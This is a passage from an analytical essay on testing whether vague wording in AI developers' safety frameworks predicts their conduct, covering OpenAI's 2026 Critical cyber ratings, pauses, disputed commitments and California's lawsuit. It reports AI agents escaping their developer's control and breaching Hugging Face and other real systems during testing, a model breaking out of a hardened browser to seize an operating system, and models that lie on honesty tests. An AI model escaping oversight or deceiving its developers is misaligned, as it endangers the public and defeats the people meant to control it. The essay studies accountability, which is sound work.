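However, that phrase appears in only one of the two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one of them. The outsiders' case looks stronger under the other condition, which covers planning and carrying out a new attack from a general goal. But the framework also does not say how new the strategy must be or what makes a target "hardened", so OpenAI could reject the argument without contradicting the framework's text.

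On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, a model that had played no part in the intrusion. It still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system.

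Johnston thought the definition might require a result like full control of an operating system, so OpenAI may have had a consistent reason for rating the models differently. But the evidence OpenAI published covers only one browser and one operating system, which is weak support for a claim about "many" critical systems. The definition's loose wording allows a developer to resist a determination or to make one early.

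Developers have a commercial reason to avoid reporting that their models have dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings). He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. If other developers do, vague thresholds will make such decisions easier, and the developers with the vaguest frameworks will tend to report the fewest dangerous models.

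OpenAI rated one model High on uncertain evidence and announced the Critical rating itself, so its record isn't simply one of denial. But a developer may now lose less by making such a determination. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released another Critical model, with the protections built for Astra, to all users on several ChatGPT plans, and charged developers half the price of the previous version. A developer that can sell a Critical model this widely has less reason to avoid the label, so researchers can't assume that a determination in late 2026 means the same as one made a year earlier.

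OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds for all developers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that these would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Common thresholds would make determinations easier to compare, although each developer might still measure its own models.

### Pauses

When a model reaches Critical, the *Preparedness Framework* tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. A pause therefore looks like an ideal outcome, because the text names both a condition and an action. OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026:

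| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July intrusion | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | The intrusion |
| Two weeks in the summer | Some training of models intended for release | Strengthening its research environments |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Astra might be Critical |
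| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Checking safeguards and the model's behaviour |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| By November | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |

The pause of 7 August has the clearest link to the framework, but the link is loose. OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. If "halt further development" means that all work on the model must stop, OpenAI did less than the framework would require for a Critical model. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable standards, which might take a few days. On that reading, OpenAI may have done more than it had to. Another passage requires adequate safeguards during development, which limits how leniently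 a developer could interpret the halt requirement, but it does not specify when work must stop.

The earlier pauses had more to do with the intrusion. Under the framework's nearest provision, OpenAI will review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working as expected, but it does not have to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and says the company needs a broader approach than the current framework.

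A pause could count for or against a framework. A supporter can say that the developer acted on its principles, while a critic can say that better safeguards would have made the pause unnecessary. The number of pauses also depends partly on exposure to risk, as does the amount a firm writes about cyber risk, because a developer with weak models has little reason to pause. A more informative test would be whether a developer pauses when the condition in its framework is met and continues when it is not. Outsiders can judge that only if the condition is clear and they have evidence about the model.

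Comparing firms' commitments with their pauses over time could also mislead researchers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a review by seven outside experts for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Yet OpenAI paused repeatedly in the same year, more likely because its models had become more dangerous than because its commitments were weaker.

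Outsiders also learn about most pauses from the developer. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If a developer pauses without announcing it, outsiders see no difference.

### Commitments that critics say developers broke

A firm breaks a commitment when it fails to do what its framework says. Such a failure should be the most direct test of a framework, but three disputes show that it is hard to establish whether a firm has broken a commitment.

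The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

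OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that the company's experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also did not claim to have met the requirement. In the system card, it says it monitored staff's use of the model only after the fact, and accepts that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

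The framework partly supports both sides. Its table's column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, which explains why the High level is dangerous. A separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any of the main risk categories, but it is unclear whether this covers models without such autonomy.

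The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, since most readers would expect the conditions on a duty to appear next to the duty. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also said publicly that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company published it with the model instead of settling the question beforehand. The two sides agree on most of what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised.

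The July intrusion reopened the argument. Johnston told Nolan that the model that broke into Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should apply even on OpenAI's reading. Whether they apply now depends on whether a test run with hundreds of agents is a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework does not define. The distinction matters in practice because OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

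xAI's commitment was much more precise. According to Gallagher, its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents often do.

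The numerical limit settled part of the question, since the reported dispute is about which models the rule covers, not the score. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a rate of lying if it falls just within the limit. The release would count as keeping the commitment, even though the model lies in nearly half of the test cases.

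The dispute with Google is about what counts as a new model. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

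When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But the passage Gallagher quotes is about conducting evaluations, and Google says it conducted them, so the lack of a published report is not enough to show that Google broke the commitment.

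A vagueness score that rewards numbers and words like "will" would rate xAI's rule as precise, although it was arguable which models the rule covered. The rule's precision also made xAI's alleged breach the easiest to identify. If the framework had promised only "appropriate honesty", xAI could have released the same model and critics would have had no figure to cite against it. Counting alleged breaches therefore tends to penalise precise frameworks, just as counting contradictions favours apps with loosely drafted privacy policies.

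All three of these allegations also come from the Midas Project. Its public record of policy changes and alleged violations is useful, but it is an advocacy group, and the developers it watches most closely may end up with the most alleged breaches.

### Revisions

Readers can see what a developer has changed in a framework if they have kept the old version. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's explanation for the change included the pressure to declare models safe. According to Gallagher, a slowdown required by the old policy would have been commercially devastating while other developers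 kept building.

The change does not by itself break the old commitment, because a developer can openly withdraw a promise before the condition for keeping it arises without violating its framework. But readers who relied on the promise still lost something, as they did when companies dropped their emissions targets. Unlike many of those companies, which said nothing, Anthropic published a replacement and its staff gave reasons.

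Anthropic's reasons for deleting the pledge suggest that it took the pledge seriously, because a developer has little need to delete a clause that would never constrain it. A vague promise to "consider pausing where appropriate" could stay in a framework for decades. Counting every deleted commitment as a failure would therefore penalise developers whose commitments were clear enough to become inconvenient. Researchers also need to score each event against the version in force at the time, so a pause by Anthropic under version 3.0 would not count as keeping the old pledge.

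OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. It could therefore relax some of its safeguards because of competition without revising the framework. A count of revisions would miss this, though it would include Anthropic's removal of a commitment for a similar reason.

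A failure to revise can also be informative. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical two weeks later, and in late October Help Net Security was still using the April 2025 definition of Critical. The expected update seems not to have arrived in time. But OpenAI had written "we expect" instead of "we will", so it probably did not break a commitment. A vagueness score should detect this difference in wording, and outsiders can check the timing from the dates alone.

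OpenAI's stated practice now goes beyond its framework. In its August post, the company says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check these statements more easily than the framework's list of "illustrative" safeguards. A score based only on the framework would miss them, much as the climate index can miss targets that firms publish outside their annual reports.

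### When an incident bears on a framework

Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Such incidents are useful outcomes to test frameworks against because the people affected may notice them even if the developer does not.

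An incident doesn't automatically show that a framework failed. OpenAI's framework is about "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The intrusion caused no harm on that scale, but it is evidence of what the models could do and of whether the required safeguards were in place and worked.

OpenAI reports that its later tests suggest the protections on its released products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the protections were good enough, but OpenAI had not applied them to the test. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with its models. Testing a vagueness score against this event therefore requires knowing what the framework required during testing. For High models, it requires security controls during development, but safeguards against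 misuse only for external release and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. The intrusion may have exposed a gap in the framework's coverage rather than a failure to follow it.

Other incidents have no bearing on the framework. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The framework's main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, so including the lawsuits in a test would penalise it for failing at something it does not cover.

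Incident counts have the same problems as data breach counts. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the attorney general's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Axios reports that Anthropic has also found that its models breached real systems during evaluations. A developer that runs more agents will have more incidents, and one that searches its records more carefully will find more. For instance, OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of two US government agencies after reviewing its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

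### Legal records

A regulator or court, rather than the developer, can make the final judgement about whether a developer followed its framework. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. Gallagher reports that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on its signatories. A finding that a developer had broken its framework would be close to the outcome needed for a test of vagueness.

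Incident reports could also help test safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Mandatory reports that use a single definition of an incident would be easier to compare than voluntary announcements, if regulators publish enough detail for researchers to match each report to a developer and its framework.

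A disclosure law's definition of an incident determines which events are recorded. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, calls this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. A dataset built only from the law's records could omit the Hugging Face intrusion, the year's best-known incident. If California widens the law, a later rise in reports may reflect the new definition rather than worse conduct.

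SB 53 also leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. A ruling under SB 53 would concern the compliance framework, so researchers who had scored the better-known policy would be matching the outcome to the wrong document. They would also learn little from a clean record if the compliance framework is easy to satisfy.

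The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early opportunity to test the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the lack of a public finding doesn't show that OpenAI complied. Outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the allegation and rejected it or never opened a case, just as they can't tell whether the SEC reviewed a filing that received no comment letter.

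California acted more openly after the intrusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

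The suit is an enforcement action over AI safety, but the complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight while it missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press, the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

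OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The reply gives a fair reason not to compare developers by their number of incidents, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were false. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

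Vague wording could affect the deception claim, because a statement must be definite to be proven false. An assurance of constant oversight is fairly definite. OpenAI is less definite in its framework, where it warns readers not to treat its list of safeguards as a "definitive checklist". Judges in shareholder suits have also tended to accept general wording more readily than specific wording. OpenAI could therefore win on this point because it promised little in its framework, or lose because of something it said elsewhere.

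The nuisance claim need not depend on any promise, so a verdict on it may not show whether OpenAI kept the commitments in its framework. For a test of vagueness, the evidence in the case may be more useful than the verdict. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case makes internal test results or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations public, outsiders could compare OpenAI's decisions with its framework without relying on the company's account.

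## How a vagueness score for AI safety frameworks could be tested

California's lawsuit may eventually show how one developer treated its commitments. To test a vagueness score, researchers would need similar evidence about many commitments by several developers, and scores fixed before the events. Several groups have already scored the frameworks, and one has scored how well AI companies kept an earlier set of promises.

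### Scores for frameworks and for conduct

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has the most detailed ratings of the frameworks' text. In it, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI developers manage risk, rated 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't cover, 25% for sparse details, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. The overall score is a weighted average.

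Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best treatment of each criterion from its competitors would score 54%. One researcher gave the first scores for three of the four groups of criteria and another did the fourth. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores, but they could see the first scores, so the process doesn't show how closely independent raters would agree. The researchers published their reasons, so anyone can dispute a particular score.

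Firm wording raises the score. Google DeepMind, which used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", scored one point below Meta. AI Lab Watch, which also considers developers' wider safety practices, had rated Google DeepMind far above Meta.

The score also depends on what a framework covers. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit. Cohere stated clearly that it excluded some risks, including nuclear ones, because it thought the research on them was immature, but it scored no more than 10% on justifying its exclusions. A low score can mean that a framework is vague, that it leaves something out, or that SaferAI was unconvinced by a clear statement. A test of vagueness would have to separate these three causes.

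SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its score for Anthropic doesn't reflect the changes in version 3.0.

Most importantly, SaferAI warns that it takes each framework's text at face value. Its scores may therefore be too low for a developer with good internal practices and a thin document, or too high for one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. The researchers cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

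The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both their documents and their conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators and their own judgement about which mattered most. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The indicators include each company's record of safety incidents, so a researcher couldn't fairly test whether the overall grade predicts those incidents.

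The index has a separate grade for frameworks, which avoids this problem. But its reviewers worked with SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two sets of ratings would only weakly confirm either. The Future of Life Institute itself calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on its reviewers' reading of companies' public messages and conduct, not on a statistical test.

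*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' conduct. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and watermarking. The researchers divided these into 30 indicators and searched the companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence and 0 if they didn't. The average company satisfied about 53% of the indicators, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

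A zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, since it may have kept the promise without saying so. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a company has good reason not to describe such defences to thieves. (The abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and the main text gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible given the company scores that the researchers report.)

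High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, often because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

All the companies signed much the same text, so its wording can't explain why OpenAI scored higher than Apple. Testing a vagueness score requires promises that differ in wording.

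### A correlation that proves little

Eight companies appear in both the SaferAI and White House studies. Their scores are below, along with the Future of Life Institute's grades for the frameworks of the four companies it covered:

| Company | Framework score (SaferAI) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Conduct score (White House study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 80% |
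| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 67% |
| Google | 20% | C | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% |

The correlation between the framework and conduct scores is about 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.35 to 0.97. A defender of the framework scores could easily present this as proof that they work.

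But the conduct came first, since the White House evidence ends in December 2024 and SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. Both scores also reward companies for publishing a lot about safety, which is easier with a large policy staff. The two scores could therefore be highly correlated even if no developer ever consulted its framework.

### Evidence from other kinds of rules

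No published study seems to have tested whether the wording of AI safety frameworks predicts what developers later do. The closest work concerns prediction markets, where people bet on future events and written rules determine who gets paid. Traders sometimes dispute the result, so researchers have a public record of which rules led to disputes.

Hall and Paschal's *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026) examined the rules of 10,000 contracts from the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket. A language model graded each contract from 0 to 3 on ten kinds of flaw, and a second model used the grades to predict disputes, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 on contracts it was not trained on. The most predictive flaws were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for settling the question. AI developers and their critics have argued over similar ambiguities,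 such as which models a rule covers.

This result is encouraging, but Hall and Paschal point out that the language model may have been trained on text about famous disputes. They also note that some events may be both hard to write rules for and likely to cause disputes, in which case clearer wording wouldn't help much. The same could be true of a framework's rules on, say, AI systems that deceive their developers.

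In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that the clarity of a Polymarket contract's rules doesn't play a decisive role in whether traders dispute it. They gave four language models 12 examples and the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed contracts, and asked which of these contracts traders would dispute. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

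The results don't support such a strong conclusion. An accuracy of 40% on 1,098 contracts is too far below 50% to be bad luck. Reversing that model's answers would have made them right 60% of the time, so the rules must contain some information about disputes, even if it is only the topic of the contract. The contrast with Hall and Paschal suggests that researchers should grade particular flaws and learn from real disputes which ones matter, instead of relying on a model's overall assessment. But the two studies used different samples, so the method may not explain all of the difference in their results.

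Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, have another alternative to asking a model for its opinion. They give several raters a rule and a concrete case, and ask whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. If p is the average support for "permitted", the disagreement is

disagreement = 4p(1 − p)

A case scores 1 if 30 raters split evenly, 0.36 if they split 27 to 3, and 0 if they all agree. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over many cases.

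In their main test, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies on campus speech and had 30 people apply each one to 20 cases based on real controversies. They then had a language model play raters with different backgrounds. Its ambiguity scores correlated at 0.48 with the human ones, while a model that rated each policy's ambiguity directly did much worse. With only 20 policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.48 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.76. Dong and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the measure predicts conflict in practice.

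Their approach would suit safety frameworks because it can detect uncertainty about what a rule covers. If raters had tried to apply xAI's limit on lying to a coding model, they might well have disagreed, and researchers would have found this uncertainty before xAI released such a model.

### Broken commitments that nobody can count

The main obstacle to a test is that vague wording affects the outcome as well as the score. A commitment is checkable if an outsider with the evidence could say whether the developer kept it. Take two invented developers, and assume that outsiders have all the evidence they need:

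| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 20 | 20 |
| Checkable commitments | 20 | 5 |
| Commitments broken | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) |
| Broken commitments that outsiders can identify | 2 | 2 |
| Identified failures as a share of checkable commitments | 10% | 40% |

Firm B breaks four times as many commitments as Firm A, but a journalist counting the known failures would find two at each. A researcher using those counts as the outcome would conclude that vagueness makes no difference.

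Dividing by the number of checkable commitments gives the right answer here, 10% for A and 40% for B, but only because B breaks its checkable commitments as often as the others. If B takes more care where it can be caught, it might break one of the five checkable commitments and seven of the other 15. The calculation would then give 20%, even though B had still broken eight of its 20 commitments. The error could also go the other way, because a numerical limit is easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" care. If B broke three of its checkable commitments and five of the others, the calculation would give 60%.

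Outsiders can't check 15 of developer B's 20 commitments. Without an assumption about those 15, they know only that B broke between 2 and 17 of the 20, or between 10% and 85%. Developer A's rate is exactly 10%. Reporting a single failure rate for each developer hides this difference.

Outsiders lack much of the evidence they would need to judge whether a developer kept its commitments. A promise to let no more than 50 employees copy a model's weights can be checked in principle, but only the developer knows how many employees can copy them. When researchers can't judge whether a commitment was kept, they should record whether the cause was its wording or missing evidence. Otherwise, a precise promise about secret security work will look as vague as a promise to "take security seriously".

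### Too few developers

The obvious test would be to correlate vagueness scores with failure rates across developers. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, which would be impressive for a text measure. With 12 developers, the test would have only about a 38% chance of producing a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 29 developers.

A significant result could also mislead. With 12 developers, the correlation in the data has to be at least about 0.58 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result will exaggerate it. A correlation of exactly 0.5 in the data would have a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, which includes both no correlation and a strong one.

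More frameworks would help, but few are left to add. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six more companies had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so. Even if all six did, bringing the total to 18 developers, the test would have only about a 57% chance of success.

Researchers can get more data by following individual commitments. Twelve developers with 20 commitments each would give 240. But these are not 240 independent pieces of evidence, because a developer that cuts its safety staff may break several commitments at once. If there are m commitments per developer, and the outcomes of any two by the same developer have a correlation of ρ, the effective number for comparing developers is

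effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.1, the 240 commitments are worth about 83 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.3, they are worth about 36.

Comparing vague and precise commitments by the same developer largely avoids this problem. OpenAI's size, culture and finances are the same for all its commitments, so they can't explain why it keeps some and breaks others. Comparing Anthropic with Cohere would be a less fair test of the wording because the result would also reflect other differences between the companies.

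### A proposed test

Researchers could first split each framework into individual commitments, such as "we will test every new model for cyber capabilities before release". They would then score each commitment on whether it specifies what the developer must do, when, for which models, and who decides. They could also have raters apply each commitment to invented cases, following the method of Dong and colleagues. The raters should separately judge how important each commitment is, because a developer could otherwise improve its record by making and keeping trivial commitments.

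The researchers would have to publish these scores before the period in which they measure conduct. For instance, they could score the frameworks in force at the end of 2026 and follow the developers through 2027. This would also keep a language model from using news about the outcome in its ratings. The researchers should specify which version they score, because developers revise their documents. SaferAI notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4 had already exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. A researcher who scored only the final version would not find the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded.

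At the end of the year, at least two coders who hadn't seen the scores would independently judge each commitment as kept, broken or undecidable, and give a reason for any undecidable case. They would set aside commitments whose conditions never arose, so that a developer gets no credit for a pause it never had to make. Developers would have no say in the coding. Gallagher says that companies now "write their own safety rules and then judge their own performance".

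The coders can't be completely blind, since they have to read a commitment to decide whether the developer kept it. If they call it undecidable, they may be agreeing with the first raters that it sounds vague. To limit this, a separate team could first record what each developer did, without seeing the exact wording of its commitments. The coders would then compare the wording with a fixed set of facts. Choosing coders who haven't taken a public position would also help, though this may be difficult in a small field. For example, the Future of Life Institute's panel includes the founder of Encode, and Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

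Coders would disagree substantially. In the White House study, two raters agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and Wang and colleagues named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. If both raters gave positive scores about half the time, that agreement rate corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. The same rate would be expected if each rater independently got about 14% of the scores wrong. With that much error, true failure rates of 10% and 40% would appear as about 21% and 43%, narrowing the gap by more than a quarter.

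Wang and colleagues settled disagreements through discussion, which is sensible if the aim is one final score. In a test of vagueness, the original disagreements are part of the outcome, so researchers should analyse and publish them before anyone discusses them.

The main analysis would ask whether the score improves on a simple baseline. Let V be the vagueness of a commitment and let P be the probability that the coders find its wording too unclear to decide:

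log(P / (1 − P)) = company + date + βV

The company term accounts for some developers being more cautious or more open than others, and the date term accounts for changes in drafting habits and legal requirements over time. If β is positive, then among commitments made by the same company at the same time, the vaguer ones were harder to judge. A score that only identifies which company wrote the text would add nothing to this model.

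The researchers could repeat the analysis with broken commitments as the outcome, but this test would be weaker. If coders can decide whether a commitment was broken for only half of the 240, and these divide evenly into vague and precise ones, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 30%, but would probably miss one between 10% and 20%. The vague group would actually be smaller than the precise one, because coders would be unable to decide more of its commitments. The researchers should therefore report a range for each failure rate, treating undecidable commitments the same way as dropped climate targets.

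### What would count against the score

If the researchers don't say in advance what would count as failure, supporters of the score can explain away almost any result, just as they could explain away a correlation between specific disclosure and data breaches.

The clearest prediction is that coders will find vague commitments undecidable more often than precise ones. The researchers might treat a difference of less than 15 percentage points as too small to be useful. The score would then fail if the top of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was below 15 points, and pass if the bottom was above zero and the top was at least 15 points. Any other result would be inconclusive.

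If the test used 120 vague and 120 precise commitments, and about 30% of them were undecidable, the interval would extend roughly 12 points on either side of the estimate. A useless score would therefore usually fail the test rather than produce an inconclusive result. The interval would be somewhat wider if commitments by the same developer succeed or fail together, and the researchers should allow for this when they choose the limit.

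Even a score that passes would only have been shown to identify commitments that are hard to enforce. SaferAI makes a further claim, that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what companies will do. Forecasters could test this. Before 2027, one group could read a developer's commitment on, say, publishing test results, and estimate the chance that it will publish them within 30 days of its next major release. Another group would make the same estimate without seeing the commitment. The error of each forecast is

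error = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the developer publishes in time and 0 if it doesn't. If precise commitments are more informative, reading them should reduce the error more than reading vague ones does. For example, the average error might fall from 0.20 to 0.10 for precise commitments, but only from 0.20 to 0.19 for vague ones. This is the same kind of interaction that Hope and colleagues found for analysts' price ranges, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a developer broke its word. It still needs outcomes that outsiders can see, however, so it can't cover secret security work.

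### Is vagueness sincere flexibility?

Developers can fairly object that they use loose wording because they don't yet know what the right safeguards are. A company that promises a particular defence in 2026 may find in 2027 that it doesn't work, and keeping the promise would then be worse than breaking it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025), which compares rules for AI systems with legislation, accepts that ambiguity can reflect legitimate trade-offs but says it also routinely causes problems.

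If this defence is right, a framework can score high on vagueness because the firm is honest about its uncertainty, and the test above wouldn't rule that out, since an undecidable commitment can still be sincere. Researchers can still look for signs of sincerity, because real uncertainty should produce a particular pattern of vagueness.

Vague wording should be most common where the science is least settled, such as safeguards against models that deceive their developers, and rare on questions like who can stop a release or when the developer will publish its test results. SaferAI found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Uncertainty about AI may excuse some vagueness where the science is unsettled, but a company should know who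 makes its decisions.

If the defence is right, wording should also become more precise as developers learn. Researchers could test this by comparing successive versions of a framework, provided they distinguish commitments that became vaguer from those the developer openly replaced. SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. This counts against the defence, though a developer may have had a good reason that it didn't publish.

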